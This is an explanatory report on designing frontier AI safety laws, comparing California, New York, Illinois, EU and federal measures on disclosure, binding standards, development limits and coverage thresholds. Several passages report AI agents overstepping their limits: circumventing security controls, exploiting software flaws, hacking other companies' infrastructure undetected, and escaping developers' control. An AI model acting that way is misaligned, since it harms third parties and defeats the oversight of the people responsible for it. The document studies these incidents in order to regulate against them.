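# Designing a frontier AI safety law: disclosure duties for developers and the regulator's power to enforce standards

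## What a frontier AI law regulates and which laws exist

A frontier AI law places safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier models. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A single model can write software, summarise contracts and help plan laboratory experiments, and its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it.

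Most AI legislation regulates how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the European Union's regulation of that name, describes four levels of risk that depend on what a system is for. The regulation bans nine practices, including social scoring, and treats the sorting of job applicants' CVs as high-risk. A frontier law regulates the model itself, whatever it is used for, and places the duties on the developer. The EU also has rules of this sort, in a separate part of the AI Act on general-purpose models. SB 1047, a California Senate bill of 2024, would have bound auditors and the companies that supply computing power as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. The laws that California and New York have passed since then bind only developers. Few companies are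 large enough to be subject to the full duties today, though KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) projects that the number could rise quickly before 2030.

The case for legislating rests largely on the fact that developers know more about their models than governments do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that frontier models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and that much of the expertise needed to judge such risks sits inside the companies. Unless a law provides otherwise, governments have to rely on what developers choose to publish to learn what a new model can do.

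### The stages of a model's life

A model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network text, code and images and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of data. Pre-training can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. The developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This further training turns the predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. The finished weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared therefore include some duty to keep weights secure.

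Lawmakers usually pick out frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. It is a total, not a speed. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens (fragments of words) and then by six. For a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens this gives

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations,

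which lies above the line in the EU's rules and below the one in California's. The attraction of the measure is that a developer can work it out before the run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The count does not stop at pre-training, either. SB 53, California's frontier law of 2025, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, includes any later substantial modification, as the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains.

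A law can impose duties before training begins. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required a developer to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down completely, among other things, before its first training run. SB 53 has no such precondition, but it can cover a company before it has a finished product. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to be large enough to qualify.

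Developers test models both during and after training. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tries to evade the people monitoring it. They also pay people to attack its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. A law can require these tests, require the developer to publish the results, or have outsiders repeat the tests. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far third parties were involved.

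The next stage is internal use, which outsiders easily overlook. A company's staff use a model to write code and do research, including research on the next model, before releasing it and sometimes instead of releasing it. Harm can start at this stage. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, running during research, circumvented security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. A law whose duties begin only at release would miss this stage. SB 53 covers it lightly, through confidential summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AB 1, the Assembly bill that would rewrite SB 53, would go further by requiring developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before any internal use.

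Release is the easiest point to regulate because everyone can see it happen. A developer may offer the model through its own app, let other companies' software use it for a fee, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. SB 53 defines "deploy" as giving outsiders access to a model so that they can use, copy or alter it, or build it into their own software. Giving an outside evaluator access for testing does not count, so it does not trigger the duties that come with release. When a developer does release a model, the act requires it to publish a report but not to get permission, so it may publish the report and launch the model on the same day.

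A developer's duties continue after a model is released. Developers keep modifying models that are already on sale, and SB 53 requires a new report when the modification is substantial. Serious incidents may come to light months after release, and the law can require the developer to report them to the authorities. The law can also let a regulator intervene. Under AB 1, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which according to Newsweek include orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

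### Catastrophic risk, safety frameworks and model reports

American frontier AI laws cover a narrow class of very large harms, called catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition, which New York and Illinois share, sets two conditions, and a risk must meet both. First, the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Second, the harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or it escaped the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people with bad medical advice would fall outside the definition, because the injuries would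 come from many separate incidents and in none of these three ways.

The definition requires only that the danger be foreseeable and material, so the duties built on it apply before anyone has been hurt. The EU's equivalent, systemic risk, is broader. CSIS notes that it includes large-scale manipulation, rights violations and infrastructure disruption, none of which the American laws treat as catastrophic in themselves.

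Most of the information that these laws require appears in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out how a developer measures severe risks across all its frontier models and what it will do at each level of risk. For example, it might commit the company to blocking answers about a pathogen and tightening the security of the model's weights before release if tests show that the model gives expert-level help with that pathogen. A model report describes one new model's purpose, the tests the developer ran on it, the risks they showed and the safeguards in place. SB 53 calls this a transparency report and lets developers publish a system card or model card instead, which are the names companies already use for such documents.

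Both documents existed before legislators required them. SB 53's opening findings state that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of the reporting was consistent or sufficient. Much of what the American laws have done so far is make an industry practice mandatory. CSIS compared nine policy frameworks, including statutes, bills, an industry proposal and a set of international voluntary commitments, and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

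### Duties to disclose and the power to enforce standards

Disclosure duties require a developer to tell the public or the government what it plans, what it has built and what has gone wrong. A power to enforce standards lets a regulator judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough and require better ones if they are not.

SB 53 shows the difference between enforcing a developer's own commitments and setting a safety standard. The act requires large developers to publish a framework, and the Attorney General can sue one that makes misleading statements about its framework or fails to follow it. But each developer writes its own framework, and the act lists the topics it must cover without specifying how strict its commitments must be. If a developer committed to little and did what it committed to, the Attorney General would have no grounds to sue, even if every outside expert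 thought its safeguards too weak.

Ziosi describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The evidence is also supposed to inform later, firmer rules. As written, the statute provides better for trust than for verification. State officials receive reports and can go to court, but the act gives them no right of inspection and sets up no government testing programme.

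The EU's rules already go beyond disclosure by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to reduce the risks they find as well as describe them. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. AB 1 would add "substantive requirements, embedded evaluators, and regulatory enforcement powers", according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. An embedded evaluator is an outside expert whom the state assigns to work inside a developer.

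### The laws and bills as of December 2026

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, and called for an approach based on evidence of how AI capabilities develop.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also by Wiener, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.
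- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026.
- Mid-2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, the first of the state laws to require independent audits.
- 23 July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would set up federal oversight of frontier developers.
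- 7 December 2026: Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, in the California legislature.

SB 53 grew out of the failure of SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report stressed transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, left out the shutdown requirement and the pre-training duties. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and comparisons from that year describe this stricter text. The amendment replaced much of it. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, says this brought the state "neatly into alignment with California". Illinois started from the same template and added the audits.

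The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If it does not pass before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Its sponsors drew it from a larger package, the Great American AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. That package would also displace state laws on model development for three years.

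AB 1 is at an early stage and must pass both houses before it reaches the governor. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Newsom's last term ends in January, so the bill would go to his successor. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day. SB 27 would let the state limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier AI research. CSIS observed in mid-2026 that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. It is unclear whether that pattern will hold for AB 1 after a summer of incidents.

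| Law | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | Attorney General | Have safety protocols and a means of shutdown before training |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | European Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish model reports; report incidents |
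| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, then amended | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme | Close to SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency runs the scheme | Close to SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, in House committee | Under secretary in the Department of Commerce | Publish a framework that meets federal minimums; the largest developers also hire licensed verifiers |
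| AB 1 (California) | Bill, just introduced | Office of Emergency Services, through emergency orders | Assess models before internal use and release; large developers also accept embedded evaluators |

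## Choosing between disclosure, binding standards and limits on development

A drafter first has to decide how far to let developers judge safety for themselves. Existing laws and bills range from those that leave nearly all of that judgement to the developer to those that have the state restrict the research itself.

### Five levels of stringency

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen. Under a pure disclosure law, the developer must publish that result but may then release the model with whatever safeguards it likes. If the law also makes the developer keep its published commitments, its options depend on what it promised in its safety framework.

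Under a binding standard, a statute, a regulator or a court, rather than the developer, determines how good the safeguards must be. An approval rule also requires the developer to submit its evidence and wait for an official to agree before releasing the model, much as a drug company waits for the Food and Drug Administration. Limits on development apply even earlier, restricting the research that produces more capable models whether or not any particular model has failed a test.

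| Level | What the developer must do | Who decides whether its safeguards are adequate | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and model reports; report incidents | Nobody with legal authority | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| Enforceable commitments | Follow its own published framework | The developer, when it writes the framework | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 |
| Binding standard | Meet a requirement from outside the company | Statute, regulator or court | EU AI Act, SB 1047, FRONTIER Act, AB 1 |
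| Approval before release | Wait for permission | Regulator, model by model | None of these |
| Limits on development | Restrict or stop certain research | Legislature or regulator, for all covered developers at once | SB 27, SB 11, federal superintelligence ban |

Most laws combine more than one of these approaches. AB 1 would keep SB 53's disclosures and add other requirements. Illinois's yearly audit makes broken commitments easier to detect but does not by itself make the commitments stricter.

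SB 1047 came closest to an approval rule, since it forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it left the developer to judge that risk first and a court to review the judgement later. AB 1 would have the developer assess and address severe threats before using a model, and would let the state stop the model afterwards by emergency order. The choice between requiring approval and relying on a power to stop models matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because delays in its work can hold up safe models under an approval rule but let dangerous ones through otherwise.

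Liability for damage is an alternative to all five. A liability law sets no requirements in advance and makes the developer pay if harm follows. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asked for something close to this in July 2024, when it urged Senator Wiener to amend SB 1047 so that enforcement would come mainly after a harm had occurred. The weakness of liability is that a catastrophe may cause more damage than the developer can pay for.

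### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have set a binding standard by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Courts have long applied the test of reasonable care to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, so in a dispute a judge would have decided whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Developers would also have needed a shutdown capability and other precautions before training a model, and would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm before releasing it. From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the unredacted audit report to the Attorney General on request, according to the bill text in the legislative database LegiPlex.

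An earlier version of the bill would have created a dedicated regulator. In mid-2024 the privacy committee of the California State Assembly proposed amendments that placed a new office, the Frontier Model Division, under a Board of Frontier Models and let the office update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The committee's analysts called the result "a strong framework for effective oversight" but warned that several issues needed work before it could be implemented. Wiener's final text kept the board but dropped the division.

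The industry split over the bill. OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned an AI developer, supported it. Anthropic concluded after late amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom objected mainly to what the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a model was used, so strict rules would apply to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not reject safety rules as such, and agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

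These reasons also count against SB 53, which he signed a year later. It too selects models by the computing used to build them and ignores where customers use them. But its duties were much lighter, so a governor who doubted that either bill covered the right models could consistently veto the first and sign the second. Requiring the wrong developer to publish information wastes some staff time, which is less harmful than a prohibition that keeps a useful model off the market.

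The arguments for the lighter approach came from the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. He asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead it. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill and set out principles under the motto "trust but verify".

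The group's argument starts from a lack of evidence. The companies know far more than the public, they have not settled on common norms for what to publish, and the science of testing models is immature. AI policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence, as medicine often can with randomised trials, partly because some of the possible harms are irreversible. So the group recommended policies that produce evidence as well as policies that respond to it: publication duties, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Officials could revise thresholds and seek new powers as they learned more.

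SB 53 fell short of the motto's second half. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, and "robust mechanisms to independently verify safety claims". They also warned, citing the history of the internet, that early design choices tend to last. That is a reason to start early, but also to worry about starting with too little. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had supported SB 1047, made the case for starting early when he told CalMatters that the window for regulating AI might soon close.

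SB 53 took up the part about transparency. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Its treatment of shutdown shows how far it had moved from that predecessor. According to another Assembly analysis, amendments of July 2025 would have required a developer to disclose whether it could shut its model down, but not to have that ability. When Newsom signed the act, Wiener spoke of supporting innovation while adding "commonsense guardrails" (Governor of California, 2025).

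Critics saw the act as a retreat. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the act, including its safety and liability provisions. Tech Policy Press' *California governors report sidesteps AI liability* (2025) had already criticized the working group for not addressing liability, arguing that the omission would probably stall serious legislation on the subject until at least 2026.

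### The return to binding rules in 2026

Newsom changed course less than nine months after SB 53 took effect. On 18 September 2026 he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its recitals refer to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. They also say that some company leaders had invited stricter rules.

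The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four measures:

- stationing independent verification organisations inside large developers
- having such organisations verify the documents that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would check regularly
- widening the definition of reportable incidents to cover more losses of control

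CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that Newsom's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The kill switch is the clearest example.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It drew on four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The recommendations went further than the order's four questions. According to the California Governor's release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state take over from companies in setting baseline safety standards, that independent organisations test models throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state be able to order an immediate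 shutdown in an emergency.

It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the release describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. SB 1047 contained no such power. The proposed baseline standards are also broader than any law in the table because they would apply to "all AI companies", while the statutes and bills confine their main duties to frontier developers.

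Not everyone who worked on the original approach considers it a failure. Eight days earlier, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California Report, and twelve co-authors had defended SB 53 as an answer to what they called the "evidence dilemma", in which a hasty rule may entrench a bad policy but delay leaves people exposed. They also accepted that the act should not be the last word and named self-improving AI among its gaps. The disagreement is about whether the evidence of 2026 justifies the next step, and the governor decided that it did.

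His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, seems to agree. He promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Two bills followed in December. AB 1 moves California to a binding standard, and SB 27 goes further by limiting development itself. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who supports both bills, reads them in *RTFB* as carrying out the report's recommendations and in places exceeding them.

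### SB 27, SB 11 and the limits on development

Developers already use their models to help build the next generation. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, responds to the worry that if models took over that work entirely, each generation could build a better one faster than people could check the results. Senator Becker, the bill's author, wants the state to be able to "throttle it back", as he put it in The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

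The bill would do this with two main tools, both starting on 1 April 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail. It favours the bill, and its authors have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors.

The first tool is a ceiling on the share of a company's computing power that may go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing power for research and 40 for serving customers. Under a 40 per cent ceiling, it would have to cut research to 40 units, or keep research at 60 and expand its total capacity to 150. The ceiling would therefore restrict research sharply at first but allow more of it as the company's total capacity grows. It would also give the company a reason to shift computing power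 towards serving customers.

The second tool is a waiting period. A developer could train, test and sell access to a model, but could not use it to automate frontier research until a fixed time after last changing its weights. The length of the wait is also unspecified. If it were three months, a chain of models each helping to build the next could not run through more than about four generations a year, however fast the machines worked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has discussed a similar waiting period.

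The two limits would apply to any "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and has trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), also in The San Francisco Focal, reports that the bill targets five companies and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. From July 2027 that office could also slow progress by other means or require a minimum amount of computing for safety work. The companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing, including results from staff surveys on how much AI speeds up the work.

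Even supporters of the draft find large gaps in it. Models trained with less than 10^25 operations fall outside both limits, and algorithms improve so quickly that a new small model may soon outperform the older large ones a company can still use. Lifland and colleagues expect developers to do their research with these small models unless the legislature closes the exemption. A start-up could also do the research with a large developer's newest model and pass the results back to that developer. Each company may also choose how to count its own operations, and independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the ceiling takes effect.

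Timing is also a problem. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, and an earlier start needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Lifland and colleagues fear that even April may be too late. One of them gives a median estimate of May 2027 for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and the others put it later that year. They hope the bill would gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". That estimate depends on forecasts, and on a percentage and a waiting period that nobody has yet set.

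SB 11 is a blunter measure, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. It appears to be State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes that bill without giving its number, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also reports a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A pause avoids the need to calculate shares of compute, but it requires a precise definition of what has to stop. Staff at every frontier developer already use AI in research, so a rule that covered all such use would halt most of the industry's work.

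The most restrictive proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill of September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. SB 27, by contrast, would let research continue more slowly under supervision.

Limits on development are the hardest of the five levels to get right, because the regulator must decide how fast a whole industry should move. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now backs it because he thinks self-improving AI may be less than a year away. Someone who rejects that forecast has little reason to accept the bill's risks, but could still support the binding standards in AB 1.

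### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

The argument for staying with disclosure assumes that companies behave better when others can see what they do. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to post in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens out of 100 for years, but few diners saw the scores. On the cards, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

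*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) used differences between cities in the county to help separate the effect of the cards from everything else that changed that year. Some cities made posting compulsory and others left it voluntary, and they acted at different dates. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. Diners were evidently reading the cards, since revenue rose by nearly 6 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C.

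An inspector can round an 89 up to 90 once a letter grade depends on it, so better scores do not prove that kitchens are cleaner. As a separate check, Jin and Leslie used hospital records to compare Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They concluded that the grade cards had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent. This result made the study famous because it suggested that a cheap sign in a window could prevent serious illness.

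Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader overturned the earlier finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They gathered more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades.

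The outbreak matters because the method compares the change in admissions in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere. If admissions fall from 100 to 75 in Los Angeles and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the method attributes the extra drop of 20 to the cards. An outbreak that raises the first Los Angeles figure and then subsides would produce the same gap even if the cards had no effect. Ho and his co-authors tested for this by running the calculation on other Southern California counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, and they found the same apparent effect.

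Their re-analysis concerned the health result, so the finding that customers respond to grades still stands. But the re-analysis removed the strongest evidence that disclosure had made people safer.

In a more troubling case, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these states with others, using national records of elderly patients. It found that providers became more selective about patients and that outcomes grew worse on balance, especially for the sickest. Surgeons could improve their published record by avoiding difficult cases as well as by operating better.

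Most differences between AI developers and restaurants weaken the case for disclosure. A diner who reads a C grade is the person who might fall ill. But a company that buys a coding assistant does not bear the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay more for a safer one. Public inspectors also grade all restaurants on the same letter scale, whereas each AI developer writes a long safety framework about itself, and customers cannot easily rank these documents.

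AI developers could respond much as the surgeons did, because they choose many of their own tests and can favour those their models pass. Once the state can sue companies for breaking their commitments, cautious lawyers will also advise them to promise less. Enforcement may therefore make companies follow their frameworks more closely but write weaker ones. Hospital records showed whether disclosure had made restaurants safer, but AI catastrophes are too rare for outcome data to provide a similar test.

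SB 53's defenders can answer that its disclosures were never intended for customers. The act's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), cite a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks". On this view, disclosure works if it brings evidence to people who can change the law, even if no company reforms itself. In 2026, reports of rogue agents led to an executive order and a set of bills within months, which gives this view some support.

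They also show a weakness of disclosure. The San Francisco Focal reports in its article on the self-improvement bills that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of losing control of models under development and failing to disclose the episode promptly. If he is right, the state was warned late, in the kind of case where lawmakers most needed the warning. A drafter who relies on disclosure should make the documents comparable and have someone outside the company check them, though both steps already lead towards a standard.

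### Objections to binding rules

Opponents of binding rules often begin by arguing that nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a model is safe, so a standard written today may fix the wrong test in law. Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter on SB 1047, noting that good safety practice was still a subject of original research. Bommasani and colleagues, who had no commercial interest in a model, also described the lack of a rigorous science of evaluation. *Trust but Verify* makes a version of the point in describing the evidence dilemma.

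Opponents of binding standards are right that the science is immature, but this only partly supports their case. A developer that sets its own standard relies on the same science as a regulator would, and it gains commercially from resolving doubts in favour of release. Uncertainty is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against letting an agency set and revise requirements, or against imposing broad duties such as reasonable care, which courts can apply as practice improves.

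The cost of compliance is harder to assess because many published figures concern different rules. Benjamin Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a think tank that technology companies help fund.

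In *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung replied that Mueller had misused the numbers in a study prepared for the European Commission. The figures applied only to high-risk systems, a small part of the market, and the largest cost among them applied only to firms with no quality management in place. Renda had led that study, so he was defending his own work. Both estimates predate the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so neither covers the cost of a frontier AI law.

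Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on frontier research, the threshold in SB 27, and needs 40 lawyers, testers and security staff for compliance at $500,000 each. The staff would cost $20 million, or 2 per cent of its research spending. If the law also delayed a new model that would earn $100 million a month, one month's delay would cost five times as much as the staff. Cost is therefore a weak objection to disclosure laws but a stronger one to an approval rule, where delay is the main expense. SB 27 raises a different objection, because what is lost is the progress that the bill deliberately prevents.

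Supporters sometimes overstate their side too. Newsom's executive order says California's existing laws prove that growth and guardrails are fully compatible. SB 53 had then been in force for less than nine months, and it requires little that large developers were not already doing, so its first year is poor evidence about what a binding standard would cost.

Another objection is that regulation protects large companies from small rivals that cannot afford compliance staff, so established developers may welcome rules that keep newcomers out. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Li had argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt academic researchers and developers of open models, who have no compliance departments.

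Drafters have answered mostly by exempting smaller companies. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added a revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. Mowshowitz defends the new bills in the same way, arguing that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories and so put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This argument is persuasive for SB 27, whose limits begin at $1 billion of research spending and would leave a smaller rival free to catch up. It is less persuasive for rules with low thresholds, because training costs fall and newcomers grow large enough to be covered.

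Capture can also work through people, because few experts understand frontier models well and many of them move between the companies and the bodies that advise on regulating them. The Carnegie report on SB 53 discloses that by the time it appeared, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and one of its writers to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the act. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Xavier Becerra's campaign, promised a process with "industry input" that industry would not capture. Capture matters more with a binding standard, because a company that helps write a lax one can later cite it as proof that its models are safe.

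Industry opinion has shifted toward binding rules since 2024, at least in public. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December 2026 that governments would have to define the limits of safe development in law during 2027, and that industry standards would not be enough. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has proposed legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of advanced models. According to Mowshowitz, individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the California bills, though not on behalf of their employers. Such support makes it harder to argue that binding rules are unworkable, but it does not show that the companies will accept the rules that would burden them most.

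Competition with China is the objection with the most political force in Washington. In its AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), the Trump administration presented AI as a contest for global dominance and called for removing burdensome regulation. The worry is that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones did not, and a rival government would then have the most capable systems. Becker replies that the United States "will not win the AI race" by building a system that it can "neither understand nor control".

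The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a framework slows a company very little. Some binding standards, especially those on the security of model weights, would help preserve an American lead, since a rival who steals the weights gets the model without paying for the research. The objection is strongest against a ceiling on research, which would hold back only the companies within California's reach. Lifland and colleagues accept that the bill is a way to gain time, and they want to use the months gained to seek federal and international limits. The case for acting alone therefore depends heavily on whether others would follow.

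## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law aimed at the most dangerous models needs a way to identify them before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Drafters have used the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue and its research spending as criteria. Some also let an official add individual models. Ziosi counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California handles AI risk for years.

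### The tests in each law

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and CSIS finds that it is still the reference point for most state bills. Under SB 53, a company that has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more computation than that is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, but other frontier developers must still provide a shorter model report and report incidents.

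The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 was $100 million in July 2025. Legislators had raised it to $500 million by September. Analysts for the California State Assembly attributed this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that the New York law also exempts universities doing academic research and requires some link between the model and New York.

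AB 1 would change both of California's tests. Mowshowitz reports that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. It would also replace the revenue test with one based on research spending, so the strongest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would cover more companies than current law. The spending test would close a gap in SB 53. A developer can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and under SB 53 it would escape the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

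The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 and sorts developers by both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The lower spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, roughly three times AB 1's. A laboratory with no revenue would fall outside both tiers, however much it spent.

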